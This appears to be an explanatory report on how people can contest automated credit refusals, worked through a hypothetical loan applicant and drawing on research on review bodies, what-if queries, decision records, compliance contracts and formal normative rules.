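| The model has no field for parental leave | The vendor and the lender | The vendor can change the model, and the lender can depart from its output in the meantime |
| The threshold is too strict | The lender | The lender |

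The applicant should also be able to dispute the debt directly with the credit agency, since a correction there would protect her with other lenders. But the lender should not make her do this before it looks at her proof.

The lender should answer as an organisation, through a representative with real authority. Wieringa reports that Bovens distinguishes between holding to account an individual, the head of a hierarchy, any member of a group, and the organisation itself. Blaming the employee who sent the refusal would make little sense if that employee could not have changed it.

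A diagram of who can influence an outcome can help show who can be accountable for it. *Algorithmic Accountability in Context. Socio-Technical Perspectives on Structural Causal Models* (2021) draws one for a fatal crash of an Uber test car in Arizona. The software failed to identify a pedestrian correctly, the safety driver was distracted, and the car's own emergency brake was switched off. The driver can be accountable only if the diagram has an arrow from her to the car's path. People can disagree about which diagram is right, so a lender should draw its own before a dispute and check it against what its staff can do in practice.

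### Who rules on the challenge

A bank's usual staffing may leave nobody suitable to review a clear refusal. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025) reports on interviews about lending practice by the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), a German research institute. In the process it describes, a credit agency's score goes into the bank's own model, which gives a green, yellow or red signal. The bank approves green applications and rejects red ones immediately. Only yellow cases go to risk analysts, who examine them individually and make the final decision. Front-desk staff can see the scores but have no authority to decide clear cases.

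One adviser recalled assuming that the bank could not offer a mortgage to some customers who were on parental leave. A caseworker told him that their situation was understandable and that he should process the application manually. A person could therefore consider the kind of fact that the invented lender's model leaves out, although it helped that the adviser spoke to the right colleague.

HIIG also found that no person or institution had a complete overview of the automated process. Most of the systems used fixed rules, but some employees did not know whether theirs used fixed rules or artificial intelligence. Staff who do not understand a system may accept its recommendations too readily or distrust them too much. The interviews show who has authority in such a process, but not how often analysts correct a bad refusal.

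In the loan case, an estimate of 0.58 would presumably give a red signal, so no analyst would have seen the file. If the applicant took her evidence to the front desk, the staff there would be unable to act on it.

The staff who handled the original application can review the decision quickly and cheaply because they already have the file. Many of the Australian submissions described internal review as practical, since the organisation is usually best placed to reverse its own decision, though the software company Adobe warned that even internal review could burden small businesses. However, staff who review their own work may defend it or simply run the same model again.

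A separate unit inside the lender reduces the first of these problems, but the lender's commercial goals still affect it. Its independence depends on easily overlooked details, such as whether it may approve a loan after a red signal and whether its manager also has a lending target.

An outside body, such as an ombudsman, a regulator or a court, does not share the lender's interest in the result. For private companies, the Law Council of Australia proposed internal dispute resolution followed by referral to an independent regulator. For government decisions, it added judicial review as a last stage. Courts are slow and expensive, and people who cannot afford a lawyer depend on legal aid organisations that are often short of money. Some outside bodies have little formal power over the organisations they examine, so a lender may be able to ignore an opinion in the applicant's favour.

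Internal review followed by external review seems sensible, provided the internal stage has a deadline. Without one, the lender can keep a case from reaching an independent reviewer by never finishing its own review.

Many people also want the reviewer to be human. One Australian submission asserted a right to have a person make the final decision. Others raised concerns about tired, complacent or biased reviewers, and about the number of cases they would face. National Australia Bank added that humans may remake decisions inconsistently. Lyons and colleagues suspect that familiarity explains some of the enthusiasm for human review, since most submissions proposed procedures already used for human decisions and few discussed whether these suit automated ones.

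Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) offer another explanation in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*. They theorise that people want control over the process to improve their chance of a good result, and see a human reviewer as easier to influence than an algorithm. In their online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review.

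This explains what people want, which may differ from what gives them correct decisions. If human reviewers are easier to influence, applicants who argue well will gain most, and the housing interviews suggest which applicants would lose. A lender can limit this advantage by having reviewers work from documents and give written reasons, and by letting helpers present the applicant's case.

A program would treat applicants alike however they speak, and could handle far more cases. The legal scholar Marco Almada has suggested that a trusted third party's algorithm could review decisions. It could protect trade secrets by checking, without opening the model, whether the lender followed its own rules. Dignum and colleagues mention that researchers have built a prototype of an automated arbitrator for disputes of this kind. Automated review is harder when the dispute concerns something that nobody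 wrote into the rules. A program could confirm that the lender had applied its threshold correctly to a seven-month gap without checking whether parental leave should count as a gap. People who object to an automated refusal may object to an automated review for the same reasons.

### Filling the roles in the loan case

The hypothetical lender could let the applicant bring the challenge herself or through a debt adviser she authorises. A consumer association or the supervisory authority could challenge how the model treats employment gaps without first having to find a refused applicant.

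A named credit manager would represent the lender. This manager would need access to the applicant's file and to the people who maintain the model, and the authority to carry out the reviewer's decision. The front desk could receive the challenge but would have to pass it on.

A senior risk analyst who took no part in the refusal or in setting the threshold could then rule on it. The lender's rules should allow the analyst to approve a loan despite a red signal and forbid the credit manager to give instructions about the case. A program can rerun the model with debts of €5,000, but the analyst would have to judge how the parental leave affects the applicant's ability to repay. If the analyst upheld the refusal, the applicant could take the dispute to the out-of-court body that her country must provide under the credit directive.

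The lender could also make some challenges unnecessary. In the American housing programmes, agencies had to let applicants explain the circumstances of a criminal record before rejecting them for it. The Harvard researchers suggest that an algorithm could similarly prompt for more information when a case is close to the boundary. If the lender did this for every estimate between, say, 0.55 and 0.65, then before deciding it would ask this applicant about the seven months.

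## Setting out what each party knows and can find out

The applicant, the lender and the analyst who reviews the refusal begin a challenge with different information. A party's epistemic state is what it knows or believes about the case. Four parts of that state matter for a challenge: what the party knows or believes about the inputs the system used, the true facts about the person, the model's behaviour and the norms that apply. In the lending formula, x̃ stands for the inputs, x for the facts and p̂ for the model. The formula has no term for the norms, which determine whether the lender may decide as it does, because it describes only how the lender decides.

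Belief matters as well as knowledge, since a party can be confident and wrong. The lender believes that the applicant owes €9,000 and so has no reason to ask her about it. If it sends her a refusal and nothing else, the parties stand roughly as follows:

| Before disclosure | Applicant | Lender | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs used | Does not know what the file says | Knows the file: €2,400 income, €9,000 debts, a seven-month gap | Has not seen the file |
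| True facts | Knows that she owes €5,000 and took parental leave | Believes the wrong debt figure and does not know the reason for the gap | Knows nothing about her |
| Model's behaviour | Knows only that the result was a refusal | Knows the 0.58 and the 0.65, and can run the model again | Knows the threshold |
| Norms | May know little about lending rules | Knows its policy and the law | Knows the same policy and law |

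Suppose the lender then sends her the file, the estimate, the threshold, its lending rules and an explanation that names the debts and the gap. She replies with proof of repayment and a letter from her employer confirming the leave. The reviewer gets copies of everything.

| After disclosure | Applicant | Lender | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs used | Knows that the file says €9,000 and shows an unexplained gap | No change | Has the file |
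| True facts | No change | Has proof of the €5,000 and the leave, and can check it | Has the same proof |
| Model's behaviour | Knows the 0.58 and the 0.65, but not what a corrected file would score | Can find out by running the model again | Can order the lender to run it |
| Norms | Knows the rules, and finds none on parental leave | Finds none either | Finds none either |

Even after this exchange, the applicant cannot tell whether the correct figure would have got her the loan. Further disclosure will not show how to treat parental leave, because the lender has never written a rule for it.

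### Formal models of what a party knows

There seems to be no full formal definition of what each party knows and can find out when an automated decision is challenged. Dignum and colleagues model a challenge as a dialogue but don't define what each party knows. General research on argumentation supplies some parts of such a definition.

*An Awareness Epistemic Framework for Belief, Argumentation and Their Dynamics* (2021) describes an agent by the possible worlds it cannot tell apart and the arguments it is aware of. Before disclosure, the applicant cannot tell whether she is in a world where her file records €5,000 or one where it records €9,000, since the lender might have refused her in either. Seeing the file rules out the first. Being aware of an argument is separate from knowing the facts behind it. She knows that she took parental leave, but may never have thought of it as an argument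 against the refusal. She might get the idea from a debt adviser, but not necessarily from more data.

Other models describe how knowledge spreads. In the dialogue game of *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (2013), each side has private knowledge, and when one side puts forward an argument, both sides then know the rules it uses. *Formulating Manipulable Argumentation with Intra-/Inter-Agent Preferences* (2019) gives each agent a "local scope" of known arguments, which grows with every public announcement. It can also represent what one agent knows about another's knowledge. *Polynomial-time Updates of Epistemic States in a Fragment of Probabilistic Epistemic Argumentation* (2019) uses degrees of belief, which would suit a reviewer who finds the employer's letter only partly convincing. In its example, a person's belief in an argument rises from 0 to 0.19 during a conversation with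 an automated system.

None of these covers all four points. For most lenders, filling in the two tables for each type of decision would probably be more useful than using the formal methods.

### Records kept when the lender decides

The lender can collect this information most easily when it makes the decision. Its record should include each input with its source and date, the model version, the estimate, the threshold and the lending rules in force at the time. The source and date would show who supplied the €9,000 figure and whether it is older than the repayment.

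The version matters because lenders update their models. If this lender replaced its model next month and then ran her file with debts of €5,000, any change in the estimate could come from the correction, the new model or both. The first test should therefore rerun the original file unaltered. If that does not return 0.58, nobody can safely interpret the other results.

Matthew Stewart, an independent researcher, proposes in *Beyond Explanation* that organisations keep logs for three years and run all tests on the version of the model that made the decision. If an organisation had discarded that version, the reviewer would presume in favour of the challenger, much as a court may draw conclusions against a party that failed to preserve evidence. This presumption gives lenders a reason to store old models. It could be harsh on a small lender whose supplier changed the model without telling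 it, so the supply contract should require the supplier to keep old versions.

Good records can also produce better explanations. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier project in which researchers and regulators drew up 13 categories of explanation for loan decisions. The project then built a demonstration that uses an audit trail to write explanations in ordinary language for eight of the categories. These explanations include how the lender collected the data, which might lead the applicant to the source of the wrong figure.

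### Questioning the model through a formal dialogue

The records of one refusal give little evidence of how the model treats everyone with an employment gap. *Interrogating the Black Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and Nieves, 2021) presents a procedure for finding out such things about an opaque model. The procedure is an information-seeking dialogue, in which one side asks for information that the other has. One program, the "investigator agent", asks the questions, and another, the "suspect agent", answers them. The suspect agent is a layer of software around the model. It runs the model on a set of inputs and translates the outputs into the terms of the policy being tested.

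Each answer is a pair ⟨x, c⟩, in which x is an input and c is a label such as "refused". A topic specifies which inputs the investigator is asking about and which labels the suspect may use. The dialogue has three moves:

| Move | Form | Possible use by a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Open | ⟨investigator, open, topic⟩ | Ask about applications with a gap of six to twelve months, with the labels "approved" and "refused" |
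| Assert | ⟨suspect, assert, ⟨x, c⟩⟩ | Report that the model refuses application x |
| Close | ⟨agent, close⟩ | Signal that the agent has nothing to add |

The investigator then looks for inconsistency. Two answers attack each other if their inputs are similar but their labels differ:

⟨x₁, c₁⟩ attacks ⟨x₂, c₂⟩ if x₁ is similar to x₂ and c₁ ≠ c₂

The investigator chooses a method for deciding which sets of answers are acceptable. A strict investigator accepts only what holds in all of these sets, while a lenient one accepts anything that holds in at least one. Aler Tubella and colleagues tried this on a film recommendation system. Their policy required varied recommendations, with at least ten genres, for independent action films directed by women. One dialogue about films with female directors produced ten answers, and only three of them did not conflict with any other.

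On this basis, the investigator forms a view of the suspect's "mental states" and decides whether to believe that the suspect follows the policy. This is a partial formal account of what one party believes about another. It covers the model's behaviour on chosen topics, but not the facts about a person.

The method suits a regulator better than it suits the applicant, who has no move for saying that her file is wrong. It also assumes that the suspect agent will report everything relevant, but a lender that builds its own may have reasons to leave things out. Any model with a threshold will show some conflicts, because two nearly identical applicants can score on either side of it, at 0.649 and 0.651. A topic defined only by the model's inputs cannot single out people who took parental leave, because the model has no field for it. But the design allows more participants, so a regulator could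 add one that holds employers' records.

### What-if queries

A what-if query shows what the model would output for altered inputs. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the CJEU suggested that a company could explain how far different data would have changed the result, which leaves the company to choose the data. Stewart proposes giving that choice to the person affected, and calls this "counterfactual interrogation". After an adverse decision, the person would have 30 days to request access to a test version of the system and could submit up to 50 altered applications. For each application, they would see the score, a confidence interval and their percentile among applicants, but nothing of the model's internals.

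In an invented example, a 58-year-old engineer scores 0.42 in a hiring system that requires 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and the score rises to 0.71. The employer must then explain why the year should matter.

The loan applicant could run these queries:

| Query | Debts | Employment gap | Estimate | Above 0.65? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original file | €9,000 | Seven months | 0.58 | No |
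| Debt corrected | €5,000 | Seven months | 0.63 | No |
| Gap removed | €9,000 | None | 0.64 | No |
| Both changes | €5,000 | None | 0.69 | Yes |

Correcting the debt adds 0.05 and removing the gap adds 0.06. Neither is enough alone, so an applicant who tried one change at a time could give up too early. A lender that reran the file with the right debt could also truthfully tell her that the mistake had not changed the outcome.

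With the debt corrected, the input is true, and 0.63 is the estimate she should have had in the first place. The 0.69 comes from a false input, with the gap removed, and is the model's estimate for someone who had worked throughout. It shows how much the gap lowered her estimate, but the reviewer still has to decide whether to count parental leave as time worked. After the correction, that decision concerns a shortfall of 0.02 from the threshold instead of 0.07.

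Huang and Grote also want people to choose their own queries, up to a limit. Many different changes can reverse the same decision, so a company can report only the one that suits it. It might tell a rejected job applicant that a doctorate would have helped, but not that being of a different race would have helped too. Testing one change at a time can also miss the effect of a combination. A model might reject a black woman who would also have failed as a white woman or as a black man, but would have succeeded as a white man. Testing every combination of five yes-or-no changes takes 31 queries, and six changes take 63, which is more than Stewart's limit.

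Another of Huang and Grote's examples resembles the parental leave case. A health model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and a query shows that his diet made the difference. The pattern is reasonable because vegan diets often lack iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, which tends to leave him with too much iron. His medical history therefore explains why the pattern fails for him. Similarly, the loan applicant can use a query to show that the gap affected the decision, and her employer's letter to argue that the gap is weak evidence of whether she will repay.

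Many people will not know what to test. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient who knows everything about her own life but cannot tell which detail explains her headache. They suggest help from case workers who know the field and the model, and who could start with the most likely errors or spread the queries over different kinds of information. Stewart proposes that standard tests run automatically on request, using 10 to 15 of the 50 queries, with a report in plain language. *Humans in the Contestability Loop* studied a welfare fraud detection system and found that the counsellors who help people contest its results gave priority to information about the procedure and to interactive tools for exploring the predictions.

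Queries are more useful for learning whether a known error mattered, and whether the model relies on something it should not, than for finding a wrong debt figure, which the file would show. Huang and Grote require only enough information to start a review, which is less than a reviewer would need to reverse the decision. Stewart's criteria also provide grounds for an appeal but do not automatically reverse the decision. These grounds include any harmless change that carries the score across the threshold or moves the person by more than 15 percentile points. A lender would dispute that removing an employment gap is harmless, and would then have to justify counting this particular gap.

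### Does access to evidence help people win?

*Beyond Explanation* examines 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025 in which people or public bodies challenged automated decisions. Of these, 120 had been resolved. Challengers with full or partial access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 resolved cases, compared with 1 of 11 for those without access. In the one successful case without access, California reversed mass lockouts from a benefits system in response to a public outcry rather than legal argument.

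The difference is very large, but it does not show that access causes success. Lawyers tend to turn down cases they cannot prove, and judges may grant access more readily when a case already looks strong. Companies that face damaging evidence often settle, and challengers who find nothing may drop out. Stewart acknowledges this and calls the finding diagnostic rather than causal.

The coding adds to the uncertainty. Stewart coded every case alone, with no independent check, then recoded 50 of them two weeks later and reached the same answer on access in 47. In borderline cases, Stewart counted challengers who could make specific, testable claims about a system as having partial access, and those with only general complaints as having none. That rule favours finding a link between access and winning, because specific claims are also more likely to win. The totals also vary within the paper.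 A second table gives 1 of 13 and 101 of 108, and the case list marks three defeats as having no access, although the text treats them as cases with access.

Six of the eight defeats with access were lawsuits against online platforms, which American law largely shields from liability for what their users post. The challengers had the evidence and still lost. Stewart therefore distinguishes five ways in which a challenge can fail, shown here with the loan case:

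1. Opacity: the lender refuses and gives no reason.
2. Explanation without evidence: it names the debts and the gap, but the applicant cannot check the figures or test the model.
3. Evidence without a forum: she can prove that the debt is wrong, but nobody has to consider her proof.
4. A forum without standards: a reviewer listens to her and may decide however he likes.
5. Standards without remedies: the reviewer agrees with her, and the lender leaves the refusal in place.

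Stewart argues that current rules deal mainly with the first failure. This understates the existing rights to see and correct a file. Stewart's criticism is stronger for testing, because neither right lets the applicant see what the model would have done with the correct figure.

### What legal experts made of credit explanations

State and colleagues asked legal experts to judge the kinds of explanation a bank could generate for an opaque model. They contacted about 30 specialists in European data protection law, received nine usable questionnaires and held six interviews. In the questionnaire, the experts acted as the internal legal consultant of a hypothetical bank, looking at loans refused by a real model trained on German credit data.

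The experts saw explanations from three widely used tools. SHAP scores how much each input contributed, either on average across all applicants or for one person. DiCE lists altered versions of the application that would have succeeded. LORE gives a rule that led to the refusal and another that would have led to approval.

The experts generally found these explanations incomplete, hard to understand, and unsuitable for contesting a decision or checking whether it was lawful. SHAP's averages did worst because they contain nothing about the individual customer. DiCE did somewhat better. A small majority thought it suitable for contesting a decision, and one expert noted that customers could use it to check that the bank had entered their data correctly. But the experts still thought it inadequate for judging lawfulness or fairness. Some found LORE fairly clear, but one wrote that "this is too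 difficult for a random bank consumer".

Nine experts are too few to establish how well these methods work, and only four of them saw LORE. They also judged on behalf of customers, none of whom took part. But they were specialists in the relevant law, and if they struggled, most applicants would presumably struggle more. Their assessments were nearly the same for a customer the model had refused correctly and one it had refused by mistake. Several wanted written reasons alongside the charts, and in two interviews experts asked for a justification as well as an account of how the model worked. A chart showing that debts counted heavily would be much less useful to the loan applicant than a sentence saying that the bank had recorded debts of €9,000.

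### Trade secrets, gaming and privacy

A lender may fear that queries will let outsiders copy its model, and 50 queries could be enough to copy a simple one. Many credit scorecards just add up a weighted value for each input, so about one query per input can recover all the weights if the queries return exact scores. In the loan case, the effects of the debt and the gap add up exactly, as they would in a simple scorecard. Stewart's answer to the lender, that 50 queries explore less than 1% of the possibilities when a model has 10 to 50 inputs, holds for a complicated model.

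The lender could protect itself by rounding the scores, or by having the reviewer run the applicant's queries and report the results. With rounding, an applicant who sees only "refused" after correcting her debt would not learn that she had come within 0.02 of approval. Having the reviewer run the queries seems better, provided the applicant still chooses them. The experts whom State and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether explanations threaten a bank's interests, though reverse engineering came up as a technical risk.

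Another worry is gaming, since an applicant might use queries to learn what to write on her next application. This matters little for debts and income if the lender verifies them, because she would need documents to match, but it matters more for details that nobody checks. Stewart points out that American civil rights groups have tested landlords with paired applications since 1968 without widespread gaming. The comparison is imperfect, since those tests concern yes-or-no decisions and are run by trained testers. For fraud detection, where people have a strong reason to evade the system, Stewart would allow access only through licensed representatives and after a delay. Huang and Grote add that privileged people are better placed to exploit what they learn about a model, which could widen existing inequalities.

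Companies can cheat as well. A lender could program its test version to treat men and women alike even though the live model does not, much as some carmakers programmed engines to emit less during emissions tests. A regulator can guard against this by running unannounced tests and by requiring the lender to log any difference between how it processes test and live applications.

Answers to many queries can reveal information about the people whose data trained the model. Huang and Grote note that technical protections against this work only if the number of queries is limited, and each query withheld from an applicant lowers her chance of finding an error. They would set the limit according to what is at stake, which suggests allowing more queries for a mortgage than for a phone contract. Comparing an applicant with similar people threatens privacy more directly, because she would need to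 see something of their files. The reviewer could look at those files instead and tell her only whether the lender had approved other applicants with the same income, debts and employment gap.

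## Writing the standard the decision is tested against

The analyst reviewing the refusal now has the applicant's file, her evidence and the results of her what-if queries, but no rule from the lender on how to count parental leave. One analyst might treat the leave as time worked and approve the loan, another might treat it as unemployment and refuse, and the applicant could not show that either had made a mistake.

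With a written standard, the analyst knows what to test the decision against and the applicant knows what she has to prove. The lender needs one too if it wants to justify a refusal as well as explain it. Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that in credit scoring the EU's right to an explanation should include a legal justification alongside the technical account, because a narrower right would not protect people in practice.

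The standard can be written in ordinary prose. Logic-based designs translate it into a formal language so that a program can check a decision against it and a reader can see which rules overrode others.

### The compliance contract

*Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) proposes that every contestable system should come with a "compliance contract", a formal specification of the rules it must obey. A challenge is then a request to check whether the system followed that specification in a particular case.

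Their example is Lufthansa, whose automated pricing raised fares by up to 30% after a competitor, Air Berlin, went bankrupt. Lufthansa first responded that the algorithm had acted autonomously, which the German competition authority considered irrelevant. Airlines sell similar seats in price tiers, starting with the cheapest. The authority cleared Lufthansa after the airline showed that its cheaper tiers had sold out and that prices within each tier were comparable to those of earlier years.

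An organisation would write its contract in four steps:

1. Elicit the norms. Developers and lawyers list the laws, standards and policies that apply to the system, which for an airline include competition, consumer protection and non-discrimination law.
2. Interpret them as constraints that someone can check. "Comparable to previous years' prices" might become a rule that a tier's price range may not differ by more than 30% from the average for the same tier, route and day over the previous five years. Another rule might require the airline to sell out each tier before it opens a more expensive one.
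3. Formalise the constraints in a language that lets a program detect violations.
4. Validate the result with product managers, engineers and legal experts and, where possible, with users and regulators.

Most of the discretion lies in the second step. Aler Tubella and colleagues chose the 30% and the five years as figures that could satisfy the authority, but an airline that wrote 50% into its contract would pass its own test more often. The fourth step is meant to catch such lenient standards. It also means that once a regulator has accepted the contract, the organisation can have a complaint dismissed by showing that it followed the contract.

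When someone challenges a decision, the reviewer tests it using the inputs the system received, the relevant events at the time and the version of the model that made the decision. For the airline, the events would include when each tier sold out. If the organisation has not logged this information, the reviewer can rerun the decision and watch for violations, but this will reveal only some of them.

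An organisation could instead check every decision as it is made. Aler Tubella and colleagues think this could be slow and expensive, and that many organisations may prefer to check only challenged decisions and accept penalties for any violations. That is a poor arrangement for people who never challenge a decision. A lender with only a few rules should check every refusal, since doing so would cost almost nothing.

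The contract was only a proposal in 2020, and its inventors called for trials on real systems. They expect it to work best where the regulation is clear, concerns the system's own behaviour and depends little on outside facts. A debt limit fits that description better than parental leave, because the model has no field for the leave.

### Three norms for the loan case

Suppose the lender already had a debt limit and a limit on employment gaps when it refused the applicant. Her challenge shows that the lender has no rule on parental leave, and the lender adds an exception for it.

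| Norm | In plain words | In logic |
|---|---|---|
| N1 | Refuse an applicant whose debts exceed €7,000 | debts(a) > 7,000 ⇒ refuse(a) |
| N2 | Refuse an applicant with an employment gap of more than six months | gap(a) > 6 ⇒ refuse(a) |
| N3 | Do not apply the gap limit if parental leave accounts for the gap | leave(a) ⇒ N2 does not apply to a |

Here a stands for an applicant, and leave(a) means that parental leave accounts for her gap. The arrow ⇒ marks a conclusion that normally follows but that a stronger rule can defeat. The lender must therefore also state which rule is stronger, in this case N3 > N2. *Stable Normative Explanations* (2023) uses a similar format, in which a theory consists of facts, rules and a priority relation:

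D = (F, R, >)

*A decision-support system applied to Law* (2026) describes a simple way to run such rules. The program first applies every ordinary rule whose conditions are met. It then applies the exceptions and priorities, which remove any conclusion that another rule supersedes. In the loan case, this gives the following results:

| Facts used | Norms that first support refusal | Norms left after the exception |
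|---|---|---|
| File as recorded | N1 and N2 | N1 and N2 |
| Debt corrected to €5,000 | N2 | N2 |
| Parental leave added | N1 and N2 | N1 |
| Both changes | N2 | None |

As with the what-if queries, neither change is enough alone. With both, none of the three norms supports the refusal.

The first row shows a danger in testing a decision only against its logged inputs. The lender logged €9,000, so a program would report that the refusal complied with the norms. That report would accurately describe how the system behaved, but it would be useless to the applicant. The analyst should run the test on the logged inputs to find out whether the system followed the rules, and again on the corrected facts to find out whether the refusal can stand.

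It is fair here to apply an exception that the lender wrote after the decision, because the lender had wrongly omitted it and it helps the applicant. If the lender wrote a new rule that hurt her case during the review, the analyst should ignore it and use the rules in force when the lender refused her.

The three norms also leave out the threshold of 0.65. With only those norms, the lender would have no ground for refusing an applicant who had small debts and a steady job but earned far too little for the loan. The credit directive would not allow that loan, so the lender needs a fourth rule that lets it refuse when the estimate is below that threshold.

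But that rule could cancel the exception. With the debt corrected and the gap still in the file, the model's estimate is 0.63, and the lender could refuse the applicant for a low score caused by her parental leave. To prevent this, the lender has to also apply the exception to the model's input, by not entering months of parental leave as a gap. The estimate is then 0.69, and the threshold no longer supports the refusal either.

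*Stable Normative Explanations* defines an explanation as stable if adding new elements to it does not affect its power to explain the conclusion. A refusal based on N2 is unstable, because evidence of parental leave would defeat it. A refusal based on N1 and a verified debt of €9,000 is stable, because these norms contain no exception to the debt limit. Checking stability is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large set of rules, but a person can check three rules by hand. If a refusal would depend on a rule that has an exception, the lender should first ask the applicant whether the exception applies to her.

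### Algocate

The compliance contract produces a verdict on whether a system followed its rules. *A Framework to Contest and Justify Algorithmic Decisions* (2021), by Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer, instead presents a formal model called Algocate. Freiesleben and colleagues describe it as the basis of an interactive tool that generates evidence for and against a decision. People contest or defend the decision by citing norms, and an ordering of strengths determines which arguments prevail.

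In the loan case, this kind of design would combine each norm with evidence that its conditions are met. The lender could support the refusal with N2 and the seven-month gap in its file. The applicant could answer with N3 and her employer's letter, and her argument would defeat the lender's because N3 is stronger than N2.

If the lender relied on N1 and the recorded €9,000, she would have no contrary norm to cite and would have to dispute the evidence with her proof of repayment. The ordering therefore has to cover evidence as well as norms, for example by ranking a recent bank statement above an older entry in the lender's file.

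The reviewer's ruling could have a similar structure. *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* (2024) defines an explanation of a normative conclusion as the norms and principles behind the argument for it, those behind an argument that defends it, and the priority ordering. An applicant given such a ruling could see whether she lost because of a norm, a fact or the ranking of one norm above another.

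Nobody seems to have published a test of whether refused applicants can use Algocate, or whether it leads to better rulings. Henin also applied this line of research to the French system that allocates donor hearts. There, an algorithm ranks patients by agreed criteria, such as medical urgency, that a challenger can cite. A lender whose policy is partly unwritten would first have to write it down.

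### Vague law

Legal language often leaves borderline cases open, and a formal rule has to settle them or pass them to a person. The credit directive requires a lender to use relevant and accurate information. A program can check a debt figure against a bank statement, but it cannot work out from the word "relevant" whether seven months of parental leave should count.

Parcoursup, the French platform for university admissions, shows how much a formal rule can add to a statute. *Journée sur les algorithmes d'aide à la décision publique* (Réveillère, 2023) includes an account by Claire Mathieu, a computer scientist who helped set up the platform. The law required regional education authorities to set a minimum percentage of grant holders among the pupils a course accepts. A 5% minimum could mean 5% of the offers or 5% of the places filled when term began. With help from lawyers, the working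 group chose offers, because it understood the law as a guarantee of opportunities for grant holders and not of a particular result for the course.

The programmers then moved grant holders up each course's ranking so that at least one was among the first 20 candidates, at least two were among the first 40, and so on. Because of rounding, a grant holder had to come first, which few people who read the statute would have expected.

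The loan norms have similar borderline cases. If someone takes seven months of parental leave and then spends two months looking for work, it is unclear whether the leave would "account for" the nine-month gap. The lender could write a more exact rule that subtracts the leave and compares the remaining two months with the limit, but it would still have to decide what counts as parental leave for a self-employed applicant who has no employer to write a letter.

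Formal norms are still useful when their terms are vague, though vagueness is a good reason not to let a program decide everything. The program can calculate what follows from leave(a), and the analyst can decide whether leave(a) is true and give reasons. If the same question keeps arising, the lender can turn the analyst's answer into a rule.

### Norms that conflict

Freiesleben and colleagues think basing challenges on norms and justifications is sound, but that Algocate is difficult to use in practice. It requires a complete logical specification of the norms and an ordering of the strengths of arguments. The work grows quickly with the number of norms, since three norms form three pairs and 30 norms form 435.

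A small change in wording can create a conflict. Suppose the lender had written its exception as "do not refuse an applicant whose gap is due to parental leave". For someone who took leave and really owed €9,000, N1 would require a refusal and the exception would forbid it. If the lender ranked the exception higher, parental leave would excuse any amount of debt. N3 avoids the problem because it switches off only the gap limit.

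Parcoursup's designers faced a conflict of this kind. The education authorities could also limit the percentage of candidates from outside the region. If a course needed at least 10% grant holders and at most 5% outsiders, and all the grant holders came from outside, no ranking could satisfy both rules. The designers refused to choose between the rules because their job was to implement the law, not make it. They referred the question to the legislator, who gave priority to the minimum for grant holders. Mathieu says a consistent algorithm was then easy to define.

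This suggests that ordering the norms is difficult mainly because someone with authority has to make policy choices. A lender does not need to rank all 435 pairs, because two norms that both lead to refusal cannot conflict, and many other pairs will never apply to the same person. If an unranked pair does conflict, the program should stop and pass the case to the analyst.

Dignum and colleagues let the parties dispute the ranking itself. In their example, an institution tells someone that he is too old for a youth loan because he is over 18, and he replies that he is under 25 and unemployed. If the loan's conditions made an explicit exception for such cases, his argument would be the stronger one. Otherwise, the two sides could argue about which reason should prevail.

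### A test drafted by the lender

A company that writes its own standard can make it easy to meet. If the lender set the debt limit at €4,000, its refusal of this applicant would still comply after the correction. Lyons and colleagues cite the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who doubts whether a company can give people a fair process when its interests diverge from theirs. The compliance contract is open to this objection because the company's own developers and lawyers write it and consult outsiders only where possible.

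Consultation may also miss the people the system affects most. The French biomedicine agency developed the heart allocation algorithm with transplant teams, and regular evaluations have led to two changes. But its developers acknowledge that patients have accepted the system more implicitly than explicitly.

A regulator's approval would help, but it could also make the standard too rigid. If a regulator had approved N1 and N2 before anyone thought of parental leave, and compliance were enough to dismiss a complaint, the applicant would have lost even with her debt corrected. Approval should therefore create a presumption in the lender's favour that a challenger can rebut by showing that the standard overlooks a case like hers. Dignum and colleagues allow for this, since a challenger may argue that the institution chose the wrong norm or implemented the right one incorrectly.

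To make that argument, she needs to know where each rule came from. *Record Sufficiency* treats the rule behind a decision and the authority for that rule as separate parts of the record. For instance, the lender should state that the €7,000 limit is its own policy and that the duty to use accurate information comes from the credit directive. She could then argue that the limit is unreasonable, and the lender could not remove the legal duty by rewriting its policy.

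### Compliance with a hidden reason

A lender's decision can satisfy every norm and still rest on an undisclosed reason. Suppose the lender's model marked an applicant down because she was a woman, and her file also showed an unexcused seven-month gap. The lender could cite N2, and the refusal would pass a compliance check.

Zhou and Joachims (2023), in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, tested how far a decision maker could exploit this freedom. They used records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom a program called COMPAS had scored for risk of reoffending. Each justification could cite at most two features, such as the charge and the number of earlier convictions, but not race, sex or age. It was allowed only if past defendants with those features had reoffended significantly more or less often than defendants in general. The researchers searched for every justification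 that met these conditions and counted the decisions they could defend with them.

For 68% of the 1,235 test cases, there were justifications for both a high-risk and a low-risk rating of the same defendant. There were also justifications for 88% of the decisions of a deliberately racist model, which ranked defendants by race, and for 92% of the decisions of a model that predicted every outcome correctly. A defendant who saw only one justification would have had little chance of telling these two models apart.

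These justifications were statistical claims that Zhou and Joachims could choose from many combinations. Fixed norms leave less choice, and under N1 and N2 the lender has only two possible reasons for a refusal. A policy with 30 discretionary factors would restore much of the freedom that Zhou and Joachims exploited in their experiment.

Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that an algorithm serves contestability better by helping people understand why its decision is correct than by revealing its inner workings. On that view, a refusal might stand if the norms support it, however the model arrived at it. This seems right for a debt limit that the lender applies to everyone. It is less convincing for discrimination, because the law can forbid a reason even if a lawful one would have led to the same result.

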